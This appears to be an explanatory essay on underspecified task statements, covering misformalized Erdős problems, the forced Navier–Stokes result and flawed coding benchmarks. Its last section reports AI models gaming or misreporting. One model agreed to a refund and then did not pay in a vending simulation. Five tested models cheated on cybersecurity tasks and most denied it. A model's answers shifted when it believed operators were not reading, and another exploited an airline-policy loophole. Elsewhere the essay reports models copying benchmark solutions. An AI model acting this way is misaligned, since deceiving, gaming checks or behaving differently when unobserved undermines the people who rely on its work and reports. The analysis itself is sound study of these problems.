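For some polynomials the answer is no for the uninteresting reason that every value is divisible by the same cube greater than 1. One example is f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8, which has degree 5 and does not factor. Any five consecutive whole numbers include two consecutive even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4, so the product of all five is a multiple of 8. Adding 8 gives another multiple of 8, so every value of f is divisible by 8 = 2³ and none is 3-power-free.

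It took several attempts to formalize the problem with all the hypotheses it needed. The degree k of f must be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and for every prime p there must be some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n). A number theorist might have assumed all this without writing it down, but assumptions must be explicit in Lean, so the person formalizing the problem had to find and state each one.

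### Where formal statements go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 repaired misformalizations in its collection, which now has 7,559 statements, and sorts the errors by origin. In a translation error, the informal text was accurate and explicit, but the person formalizing it made a mistake. In an underspecified case, the informal text was accurate but left out details. In a source error, the informal text did not match what its author intended.

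| Level | Type of error | Statements repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic: misplaced brackets and the like | 9 | 3.1% |
| Translation | Semantic: overlooking how Lean defines something | 103 | 35.4% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation: wrong quantifier, dropped hypothesis | 140 | 48.1% |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | Reporting: the wording changed as people repeated it | 15 | 5.2% |
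| Source | Mathematical: the original text was wrong | 1 | 0.3% |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. One definition was meant to cover only polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. The definition therefore excluded every polynomial. Other errors came from forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0, or that subtraction among them never goes below 0, so 2 − 5 = 0.

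The other 39 cases more closely resemble the ambiguities and omissions in earlier sections. In one, a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green was meant to apply only to sufficiently large N, as specialists would assume, but the first formal version covered every N. The single "mathematical" error is problem 728.

Unclear questions probably cause more than the 13% of misformalizations shown in the table, which counts only errors that somebody noticed and fixed. A Lean expert can find a misplaced bracket by comparing the code with the text, but needs to know the field to notice that the text omits a convention.

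### Using proofs to find bad statements

An unexpectedly easy proof is often a sign that the statement is wrong. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, to try to prove and disprove each statement in the collection. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misformalizations. They then correct the statements and rerun the prover.

Problem 918, for example, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give joined points different colours. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ points has chromatic number ℵ₀. The symbols ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ denote the three smallest infinite sizes. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal wrote "at most ℵ₀", but Erdős left out "at most" in 1969, and a draft formalization followed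 the later wording.

No graph satisfies the later wording. If ℵ₁ points are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them, because ℵ₀ groups of at most ℵ₀ points contain at most ℵ₀ points in total. No two points of that colour are joined, so the subgraph they form needs only one colour, not ℵ₀. AlphaProof found a trivial solution of this kind, and commenters on Bloom's website found another for a related reading.

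A different test works for problems with only one right answer. If a prover can prove two answers from the same formal statement, the statement must be wrong. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this test in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. One of their problems asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets four. The formal version required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 had valid proofs. On school and competition mathematics, the test flagged at least 6.1% of statements from several freely available translation models, and 1.8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol.

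Lean also doesn't check whether an answer is useful. Lin and colleagues mention the problem of finding all real x with x² = 4. A solver could answer "the set of all x with x² = 4", and Lean would accept the proof. In an example from *Formal Conjectures*, the meaning of the question depends on the answer. Suppose the statement is 1 / 2 * 2 = ?, with the type of number left open. The answer is 1 for fractions but 0 for Lean's natural numbers, where division rounds down and 1 / 2 is 0. Lean would infer the type from the solver's answer, so either answer would pass. The maintainers prevent this by declaring the type of the answer in advance.

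These tests mainly catch statements that have become false or too easy, and they miss incorrect statements that are still hard. In a later audit of 100 statements used to compare AI systems, the maintainers found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Three were weaker than intended, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the intended problems, so a prover's success or failure would not reveal the difference. AlphaProof had not disproved any of the 100 statements in its benchmark runs, so those runs did not expose the four unprovable ones.

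### Correct proofs of unintended questions

In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind and several universities tried an AI research agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so people had to judge them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that mathematicians assessed the 212 responses that had passed Aletheia's own checks. They could not classify 12 as right or wrong, for reasons such as the question being open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct.

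Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant. The other 50, or 79%, were valid proofs of something else, often something trivial. Feng and colleagues say the longest and most arduous part of the project was checking whether a solution addressed the intended problem and whether it was already in the literature.

Aletheia may have misread far fewer than 79% of the problems. A misreading that makes a problem easy also makes a correct proof more likely, so misread problems will be over-represented among the correct proofs. For example, if Aletheia had misread only 70 of the 700 problems, proved 50 of the misread versions, and solved 13 of the other 630, the mathematicians would have seen the same 50 and 13.

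Most of the misreadings came from definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. For example, the "convolution" of two functions f and g at 6 can be the sum of f(a)g(b) over pairs that add to 6, such as 2 and 4, or over pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. Both definitions are standard. Someone reading the site would know which one applied, but Aletheia's prompt left both possible. Including the conventions in the prompt would probably have prevented many of these errors.

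Formalizing the question would not have prevented the error in problem 75. In a 1995 paper, Erdős asked for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any n points include a group of at least some fixed fraction of n with no two joined. Aletheia constructed such a graph, with a fraction of one quarter, though the mathematicians had to repair one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis. Outside experts then pointed out that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ points, and Aletheia's has more.

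Bloom's site had accurately copied the question from the 1995 paper, which also omitted the condition. Erdős probably intended the condition, because a 1982 paper he co-wrote already contains essentially the same construction. He is unlikely to have posed a question in 1995 that he had helped answer 13 years earlier.

A formal proof would not have helped with any of this. If somebody had translated the 1995 wording into Lean, Lean's kernel would have accepted a corrected version of Aletheia's solution.

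### The forced Navier–Stokes equations

Erdős can no longer say what he meant, but Charles Fefferman can. Fefferman wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize of $1 million. The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid with viscosity ν:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The last term, f, is an external force such as gravity or a propeller. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem:

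- **A:** With f = 0, every suitable smooth starting flow in unbounded space stays smooth forever.
- **B:** The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- **C:** In unbounded space, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth forever.
- **D:** The same holds for periodic flows.

A and C could both be true, even though they look like opposites, because the blow-up in C may need a force. If A is false, though, then C is true, because f = 0 counts as a smooth force.

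On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D by a system of AI agents, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI had given A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others. In the proof's example, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until the flow breaks down, while its energy remains finite. The result leaves A and B open. This example could not refute them, because a fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest.

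OpenAI's Lean proof uses the official formal statement, which was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and changes only technical details such as imports and notation. So nobody can reasonably accuse OpenAI of choosing a convenient one. The kernel has also checked the proof. The remaining dispute is whether the official statement expresses the question that mathematicians wanted answered.

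Many specialists were asking about a fluid with no force acting on it. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out when they write the problem, assuming that blow-up should be the same with or without it. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes on a lecture Javier Gómez-Serrano gave a few months before the announcement, summarizes the problem without mentioning a force. Scientific American concluded that the problem as written is solved, but that some mathematicians may say it was solved only through a loophole. The method depends on the force, so it is unclear whether anyone can extend it to the unforced equations.

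Fefferman did not object. "I was thrilled that the problem was solved," he told Quanta Magazine for the article *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. He gave much of the credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the strategy of using a force. Their earlier results did not meet the prize criteria because the forces they used were not smooth enough.

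That detail counts against calling the result a loophole, meaning something the author did not foresee or want. Fefferman included the force, required it to be smooth, and accepted the solution. The smoothness condition excluded the earlier and easier results. He may have expected any blow-up to happen without a force, but the result still answers the question he posed.

The Clay Institute has not ruled on the question directly, but its official description of the problem accepts C and D. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the prize rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians. No award could therefore come before late 2028, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The requirement of broad acceptance also gives mathematicians who care about the unforced problem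 a chance to object.

The agents solved the official problem, but the unforced problem, which many specialists had in mind, is still open. Using one name for both did little harm as long as experts expected them to have the same answer. Now that only one has been solved, people need to say which one they mean.

The Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra about every number of dimensions, is a different case. In July 2026 a counterexample found with an AI model showed that it is false in three dimensions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. But nobody had misunderstood the conjecture. It explicitly covered three dimensions, so the counterexample refuted it both as stated and as intended.

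### Choosing the statement

Once people agree on a Lean statement, Lean's kernel can check whether a proof establishes it. They also have a fixed text to discuss, so a critic of the first version of problem 728 could point to the missing inequality. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the kernel's check from semantic review, which means checking whether the formal statement preserves the intended mathematics. Somebody still has to do this review, but formalization makes it easier by exposing each assumption.

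If possible, the formal statement should be checked against the original before anyone starts on the proof. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built this check into *LeanMarathon*, a system that formalizes research papers. One AI agent compares the target theorem with its Lean version before others spend hours proving it, to avoid ending up with "a valid but wrong theorem". If the original text omits a condition, as Erdős's did in problem 75, the Lean version will match the text and the comparison won't reveal the omission.

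Someone also has to choose which version to formalize when a problem has several reasonable ones. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark turns open Erdős problems into 68 formal conjectures, each of which an AI system must prove or disprove. Problems 138, 208 and 812 each contained several candidate questions, so they kept the one that best captured the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest. This was sensible, because most of the unintended readings in this section were too easy. But a system gets no credit for settling one of the other candidates, because the checking program accepts only a proof of the identical statement. When they tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

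The format of a test can change the question too. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours you need to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms leave it undecided. Since a system can't prove or disprove a question that asks for a number, Adamczewski and Bloom replaced it with three conjectures, one for each value. Proving any of them would answer the original question. Disproving one would also count as resolving that conjecture, but it would leave two possible answers.

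## Benchmarks that accept only one reading

When an Erdős problem has several reasonable versions, somebody can choose one and show it to the solver. In the most widely used coding benchmarks, hidden tests determine which version counts, so a program that does what the task description asks can still fail. This is a false failure, in which the grader rejects a sound solution, and it lowers scores. Coding benchmarks also produce false passes, which raise scores because the grader accepts unsound solutions.

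### From bug report to hidden test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. A user reports a problem in a post called an issue. A developer later submits a fix, called a pull request, along with tests for it. For each task, an AI agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent edits the code, and a program then runs the developer's tests on the result. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

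A user writes the issue first, often without knowing the cause of the problem, and doesn't intend it as a specification for the tests. The developer writes the tests later to check one particular fix, and may have settled many details with colleagues in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" A solver might make the setting work, remove it, or conclude that nothing is wrong. The developers decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test requires a warning whenever someone uses it. The warning must match the wording, including version numbers, that the developers arrived at in a discussion the agent can't read.

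OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for such problems, with three developers rating each task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other defects. These figures are probably too high, because one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, independently of the others, the screening would have removed about 27% of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted that loss to get a cleaner set, and selected 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

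GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

### Auditing the tasks that a model kept failing

The screening missed many flaws. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests required a particular implementation in 49 of these tasks and checked for functions that the description did not mention in 26. The other seven had various problems.

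One flawed task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function called get_annotation, a name the issue doesn't mention, and the test file starts by importing that function. If an agent produces correct diagrams but gives its helper a different name, the import fails and the tests never run.

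Another task concerns nthroot_mod, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. It finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as with n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues. The tests cover all three, but the task description includes only the missing root. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

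Both tasks have missing requirements rather than ambiguous wording, because no reading of either description would reveal everything the tests demand.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, all of which o3 kept failing. A test that rejects sound solutions makes failure more likely, so tasks with such tests will be more common among the 138 than in the full set of 500. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole set would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is presumably higher, because o3 may have solved some flawed tasks by guessing what the tests required. Tasks with overly lenient tests also look solved, so an audit of failures can't find them.

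### Passing tests that nobody could foresee

If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. But R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Even if Mythos 5 solved all the other 418 tasks, it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Either the reviewers were too pessimistic about many of these tasks, or the model had information that wasn't in the tasks.

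OpenAI found signs of such information in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes and the fixes for every task in the benchmark are public, so both can end up in training data.

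To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only its identification number.

Remembering the original fix helps a model most when a task is underspecified. A capable model can often fix a clearly described bug without having seen the original fix. But if the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, remembering the fix may be the only reliable way to pass. Two models with equal programming skill can therefore get different scores because one has seen more of the original fixes.

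Anthropic has argued that memorization does not explain its progress. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, quotes a footnote in which the company acknowledges that its checks flagged some SWE-bench problems as memorized, but says that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 without them. The post objects that Anthropic did not name the problems or give the score without them. The footnote also compares only two Anthropic models, so it gives little evidence of how either would compare with a competitor's.

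### What a score of 80.3% means

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are larger but come from a similar source. Scale Labs, whose parent company built the benchmark, says the tasks were extracted from pairs of consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a project's code.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company also audited this benchmark later in 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined each one in detail, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the rate at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole benchmark,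 but it may be too low because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

Some of the flaws were kinds OpenAI had found before. Others were misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one that called for a single space where the hidden test expected two. Other flaws were tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers chose inadequate testing as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

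By then the top score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to Claude Mythos 5's 80.3% in eight months. The engineers' figures imply that about 24.7% of the tasks (34.1% minus 9.4%) had a flaw that could make a sound solution fail. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 75.3%. Mythos 5 scored five points more, so it must have passed at least a fifth of the tasks with such flaws.

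It could have done this by happening to choose the same implementation as the developer, which the surrounding code often suggests. A strict test does no harm in that case. The model may also have remembered some fixes or copied them. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had found that some models took solutions from a project's commit history. The Decoder reports that the firm dropped the benchmark for this reason in mid-June, before OpenAI's audit appeared.

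False failures lower the score of 80.3%, while false passes, memory and copying raise it, so it isn't a direct measure of programming skill, and the audit doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would explain only 34 points of the 57-point rise. At least 23 points came from tasks that the engineers did not judge to be broken, although models could have remembered or copied solutions to those too.

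OpenAI had a commercial interest in the audit's result, since its own GPT-5.5 had scored only 58.6%. But university researchers have since found many problems in the same benchmark too.

### How a hidden reading can reverse a ranking

Flaws in a benchmark can reverse the ranking of models if some models are better than others at picking the reading that the grader accepts. The ranking would stay the same if the flaws lowered every score equally.

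Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have two readings, and the grader accepts only the author's. Model A can solve 88% of tasks, ambiguous or not, under the reading it picks, and it picks the author's reading on 90% of the ambiguous ones. Model B can solve 92% but picks the author's reading on only half of the ambiguous ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 clear tasks | 80 × 0.88 = 70.4 | 80 × 0.92 = 73.6 |
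| 20 tasks with two readings | 20 × 0.88 × 0.9 = 15.8 | 20 × 0.92 × 0.5 = 9.2 |
| Score out of 100 | 86.2 | 82.8 |

B can solve four more of the 100 tasks than A, but its score is more than three points lower. A model's score is s(1 − u(1 − p)), where s is the share of tasks it can solve, u is the share with two readings, and p is how often it picks the author's reading. With these values of s and p, A scores higher once at least 11 of the 100 tasks have two readings. If A and B had the same p, B would score higher however many tasks were ambiguous, because the same factor would multiply both values of s.

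The effect on rankings depends on how much p differs between models. A model that has memorized the original fixes will have a high p, and so will one whose usual choices happen to match those of the developers who wrote the tests. Neither OpenAI audit measured p for different models, so the audits don't show that any published ranking is wrong.

Changing the benchmark has changed a ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a newer benchmark called DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Hidden readings may have contributed to this, but so may copying or differences in the kinds of work the two benchmarks contain.

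### The gap between author and reader

Engineers wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE from scratch, with tests meant to accept any program that does what the description asks. This avoids the mismatch between an old issue and somebody else's tests, but authors still have difficulty seeing their own text as a reader would.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task description P as underspecified if its author intends behaviour that P does not state and a reader cannot infer. These missing requirements make up the gap, Δ(P).

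Nobody can directly observe what a reader is able to infer, so Yao and colleagues use AI models as the readers. Their system, TestJack, starts with programs that have already passed a benchmark's official tests. An AI agent looks for requirements that a program may have violated and writes new tests for them. The agent keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second agent then rejects any test that checks for something the description doesn't require.

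If the description states the requirement outright, any program that fails the new test is wrong. If the requirement is only implied, the verdict depends on how many models "skip" it, meaning that most of a model's programs fail the test. If more than half of the models skip it, Yao and colleagues blame the description and let the failing programs keep their passes. Otherwise, they conclude that a reader can infer the requirement, and they count the failing programs as wrong.

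By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks (25.7%) are underspecified. One of them concerns Textual, a library for building text-based interfaces, and its widgets for displaying a log. If a user scrolls up to read an old entry, new entries should not pull the view back to the bottom. The task asks for a flag called is_following_end but doesn't define it. The flag could mean that the view is at the end of the log, or that the view is at the end and will also move when new entries arrive. The two readings differ in one case:

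| Automatic scrolling | View at the end? | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | True | True |
| On | No | False | False |
| Off | Yes | True | False |
| Off | No | False | False |

The reference solution follows the second reading, but all 30 programs the team examined follow the first. They therefore report "true" instead of "false" for an empty log with automatic scrolling off. One more sentence in the description would have made the intended reading clear.

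The ambiguity didn't make these programs fail, because the official tests check the flag's starting value only when automatic scrolling is on. It causes no failures in the other tasks among the 29 either, since the rule applies only to behaviour that the official tests don't check. Yao and colleagues assume that the official tests never require more than the description does, so they would not find a case like get_annotation. Their 25.7% is therefore the share of tasks that could start producing false failures if someone added tests based on the reference solution. It is not a rate of false failures and can't be compared with OpenAI's 30%.

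The majority rule can also classify a clear description as unclear. Yao and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway, because tests give no credit for behaviour they don't check and agents are often told to change as little as possible. Models may also misread the description in the same way. Conversely, if most models remember how a project's developers did something, the rule will treat it as something any reader could infer.

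AI models may be poor substitutes for human readers. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared what models and people pick out as important in documents, and found that models given a shared task agree with each other far more than people reading naturally do. The comparison isn't quite fair because only the models had instructions, but a majority of seven models may still represent much less variety than a majority of seven engineers.

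### Tests that accept too much

TestJack's main purpose was to find false passes. Yao and colleagues ran it on 4,487 programs that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks and found that 1,545 of them (34.4%) violated a requirement.

| Benchmark | Passing programs | Share found wrong | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
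| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had to make the music server Navidrome keep track of the image files for each album. The description explicitly requires a new database column to store the file paths. GPT-5.6 wrote code that collects the file names but never creates the column, so the server has nowhere to save them. The code still passes the only graded test, which checks that the program finds a file called cover.jpg.

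The 34.4% figure depends on AI agents' judgment of what a description requires, and on a strict standard that counts a program as wrong if it violates even one requirement, however slightly. A cheaper version of TestJack reuses each new test on every program written for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 programs, only about half of which the full version had rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified descriptions, which leave it unclear whether a program that differs from the reference solution is wrong.

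False passes and false failures are hard to reduce at the same time. Adding tests catches more incomplete programs, but each new test may turn one of the author's unstated choices into a requirement. If the maintainers of DeepSWE added a test for is_following_end without defining the flag, all 30 programs would fail.

### When every attempt takes the same wrong reading

Richter and Papadakis (2026) show in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that benchmark maintainers often can't find ambiguous tasks by running a model several times and looking for different answers. One of their examples, from a set of short Python exercises called MBPP, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Given 3, 4.5 and "pear", a function could return 4.5 as the largest number or 3 as the largest whole number. The models they tried consistently chose the largest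 number, but the tests require the largest whole number.

The researchers ran three models up to ten times on each task and compared what the resulting programs did. Depending on the model, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong in 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. For HumanEval, another set of short exercises, the rate was a little over 3%. The MBPP rate rose to between 23% and 55% when the task descriptions were deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

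Some of these programs failed for reasons other than a misreading, since competition problems are hard and a model can make the same mistake ten times. Making the LiveCodeBench descriptions less specific hardly changed the rate, which suggests that difficulty explains most of those failures, although the worked examples in the problems may also have made up for the missing details. The MBPP results are better evidence of misreading, because the exercises are easy and the rate rose sharply when the wording got worse. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and newer models have since overtaken them all.

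If model B in the ranking example chose a reading at random each time, it would sometimes pick the author's reading of any given task and sometimes not, so repeated attempts would reveal which tasks were ambiguous. If B instead settles on one reading per task, it will pass about half of the ambiguous tasks every time and fail the rest every time. Its score will look stable, and averaging over more runs won't correct it.

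### Questions with a fixed answer

The same problem affects benchmarks that ask factual questions. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real benchmark question. The question doesn't specify the championship, the year, or whether "richest" refers to income or to the owners' wealth, yet the answer key has only one answer.

In one study, an AI model classified 3,824 questions from four benchmarks as fully specified or underspecified. The underspecified share ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES. Two other models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did significantly worse on the underspecified questions in every benchmark.

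The percentages are rough because the classifier matched existing labels on only 71% of test questions, and on 77% of a smaller set that an expert had checked. If it had mislabelled 23% of clear and underspecified questions alike, it would have labelled at least 23% of TriviaQA underspecified, even if every question there were clear. It labelled 15.9% that way, so its error rate must vary, and its overall accuracy alone isn't enough to correct the percentages.

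Underspecified questions might also be harder for some other reason, such as being about obscure subjects. To test this, Huang and colleagues had a model rewrite the questions more clearly while keeping the same expected answers. GPT-4o's score on the HotpotQA question set then rose from 34.6% to 56.7%, and Gemini's on FRAMES rose from 37.1% to 57.5%. These scores measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one. TriviaQA was the exception, with no consistent gain.

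But the rewriting model was given the expected answers, which it needed to identify which reading to spell out, so it could also have added hints that made the questions easier. Huang and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound. The reworded versions of the Linda problem had the same weakness.

### Grading more than one solution

Some newer benchmarks test the grader before they test any model. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks, nearly half of which come with extra sample solutions. Some of these solve the task differently from the reference solution, while others are lazy or try to cheat. The grader has to classify them all correctly before the task goes into the benchmark. This check can reveal tests that reject valid alternatives or accept lazy solutions. It covers only the alternatives somebody thought to write, so a task author who can't see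 a second reading won't supply a sample for it.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* instead adapts its tests to each submission. Its instructions are short and read like ordinary messages between colleagues. An AI agent writes the tests by following guidelines from experts, so a program need not fail for using a different function name. The drawback is that the tests differ between programs, so the comparison between models depends on the agent applying the same standard to all of them.

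Existing benchmarks will stay in use for some time, and their scores influence which products companies buy. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish audit results, the tests' hidden requirements, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. In the ranking example, the second score would cover the 80 clear tasks, where B gets 92% and A gets 88%.

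## Misreading an instruction or exploiting its wording

When a program fails a hidden test, the only harm is usually a wrong score. AI agents also act on real systems, where it matters why an agent did something the instruction's author didn't want. A clearer instruction will fix a misunderstanding, but it may not help if the agent understood the instruction and did something else.

### Three explanations for one answer

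Suppose the owner of the website that responds in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 seconds tells an AI agent, "If the average response time is over five seconds, fix the site." The agent reports an average of three seconds, which is the median, and changes nothing. The owner meant the mean, which is 20 seconds.

The agent may have taken "average" to mean the median, which is a reasonable reading. Or it may have used a loophole, working out that the owner meant the mean but choosing the median because that also counts as an average and left nothing to fix. If the owner had written "mean response time" and the agent had understood but reported the median anyway, it would have broken the instruction. For a model, "understood" can just mean that it states the intended reading when asked, or relies on it in its written reasoning.

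Researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where a system satisfies the literal goal in a way its author didn't want, as when code passes weak tests without solving the problem. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which models had to maximize their bank balance after a year of running a vending machine. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, well ahead of its two rivals, partly by agreeing to refund a customer for an expired snack and then not paying. This was specification gaming if the author wanted the business run honestly. But the customers were simulated, so the model could also have read the task as a game in which only the balance counted.

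You can usually tell whether a model exploited a loophole or broke an instruction by checking whether the text allowed the behaviour. Telling a loophole from a misreading is harder, because both fit the text. It helps to clarify the instruction and run the task again, and to ask the model separately what the author wanted.

| Explanation | Asked what the author wanted, the model | After a clearer instruction, the behaviour |
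|---|---|---|
| Another reading | gives a different reading, or calls the wording unclear | stops |
| Loophole | gives the intended reading | stops, if the new wording closes the gap |
| Broken instruction | gives the intended reading | may continue |

Both tests can mislead. A clearer instruction is often also more forceful, so the behaviour may stop because the model gives the instruction more weight.

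Models' answers to questions aren't reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In September 2026, while investigating security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic found that the phrasing of a question changed the answer. Its Claude Mythos 5 model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read.

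### An airline rule with a way round it

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. In one kind of airline task, a customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. The answer key expects the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead found a series of steps that the policy allowed and that got the customer the new flight, so it lost the mark.

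Anthropic covered this in the model's system card, a report published with the model in November 2025, under the heading "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the card, quotes its finding that the model found loopholes without being told to look for them, apparently out of empathy for customers in difficulty. Anthropic then rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent changes by any route, and the behaviour stopped.

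The model did not break an instruction, because the policy permitted each step. The rerun also counts against the idea that the model would help the customer whatever the airline wanted. But stating the policy's purpose would have stopped the behavior whether the model had misread the policy or exploited its wording, so the rerun can't show which it did.

In one run, the model's written reasoning presented the steps as a possible solution and concluded that they were within policy. The model had clearly seen that the direct route was closed, which suggests that it was exploiting a loophole. But it may also have thought that the airline objected only to direct changes and was willing to sell the customer something else first. When the reviewer later put the case to several models, Opus 4.5 called it a tough decision and leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini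 3 sided with the airline. But they were judging what the agent should do, and a model can recognise what the airline wanted and still side with the customer.

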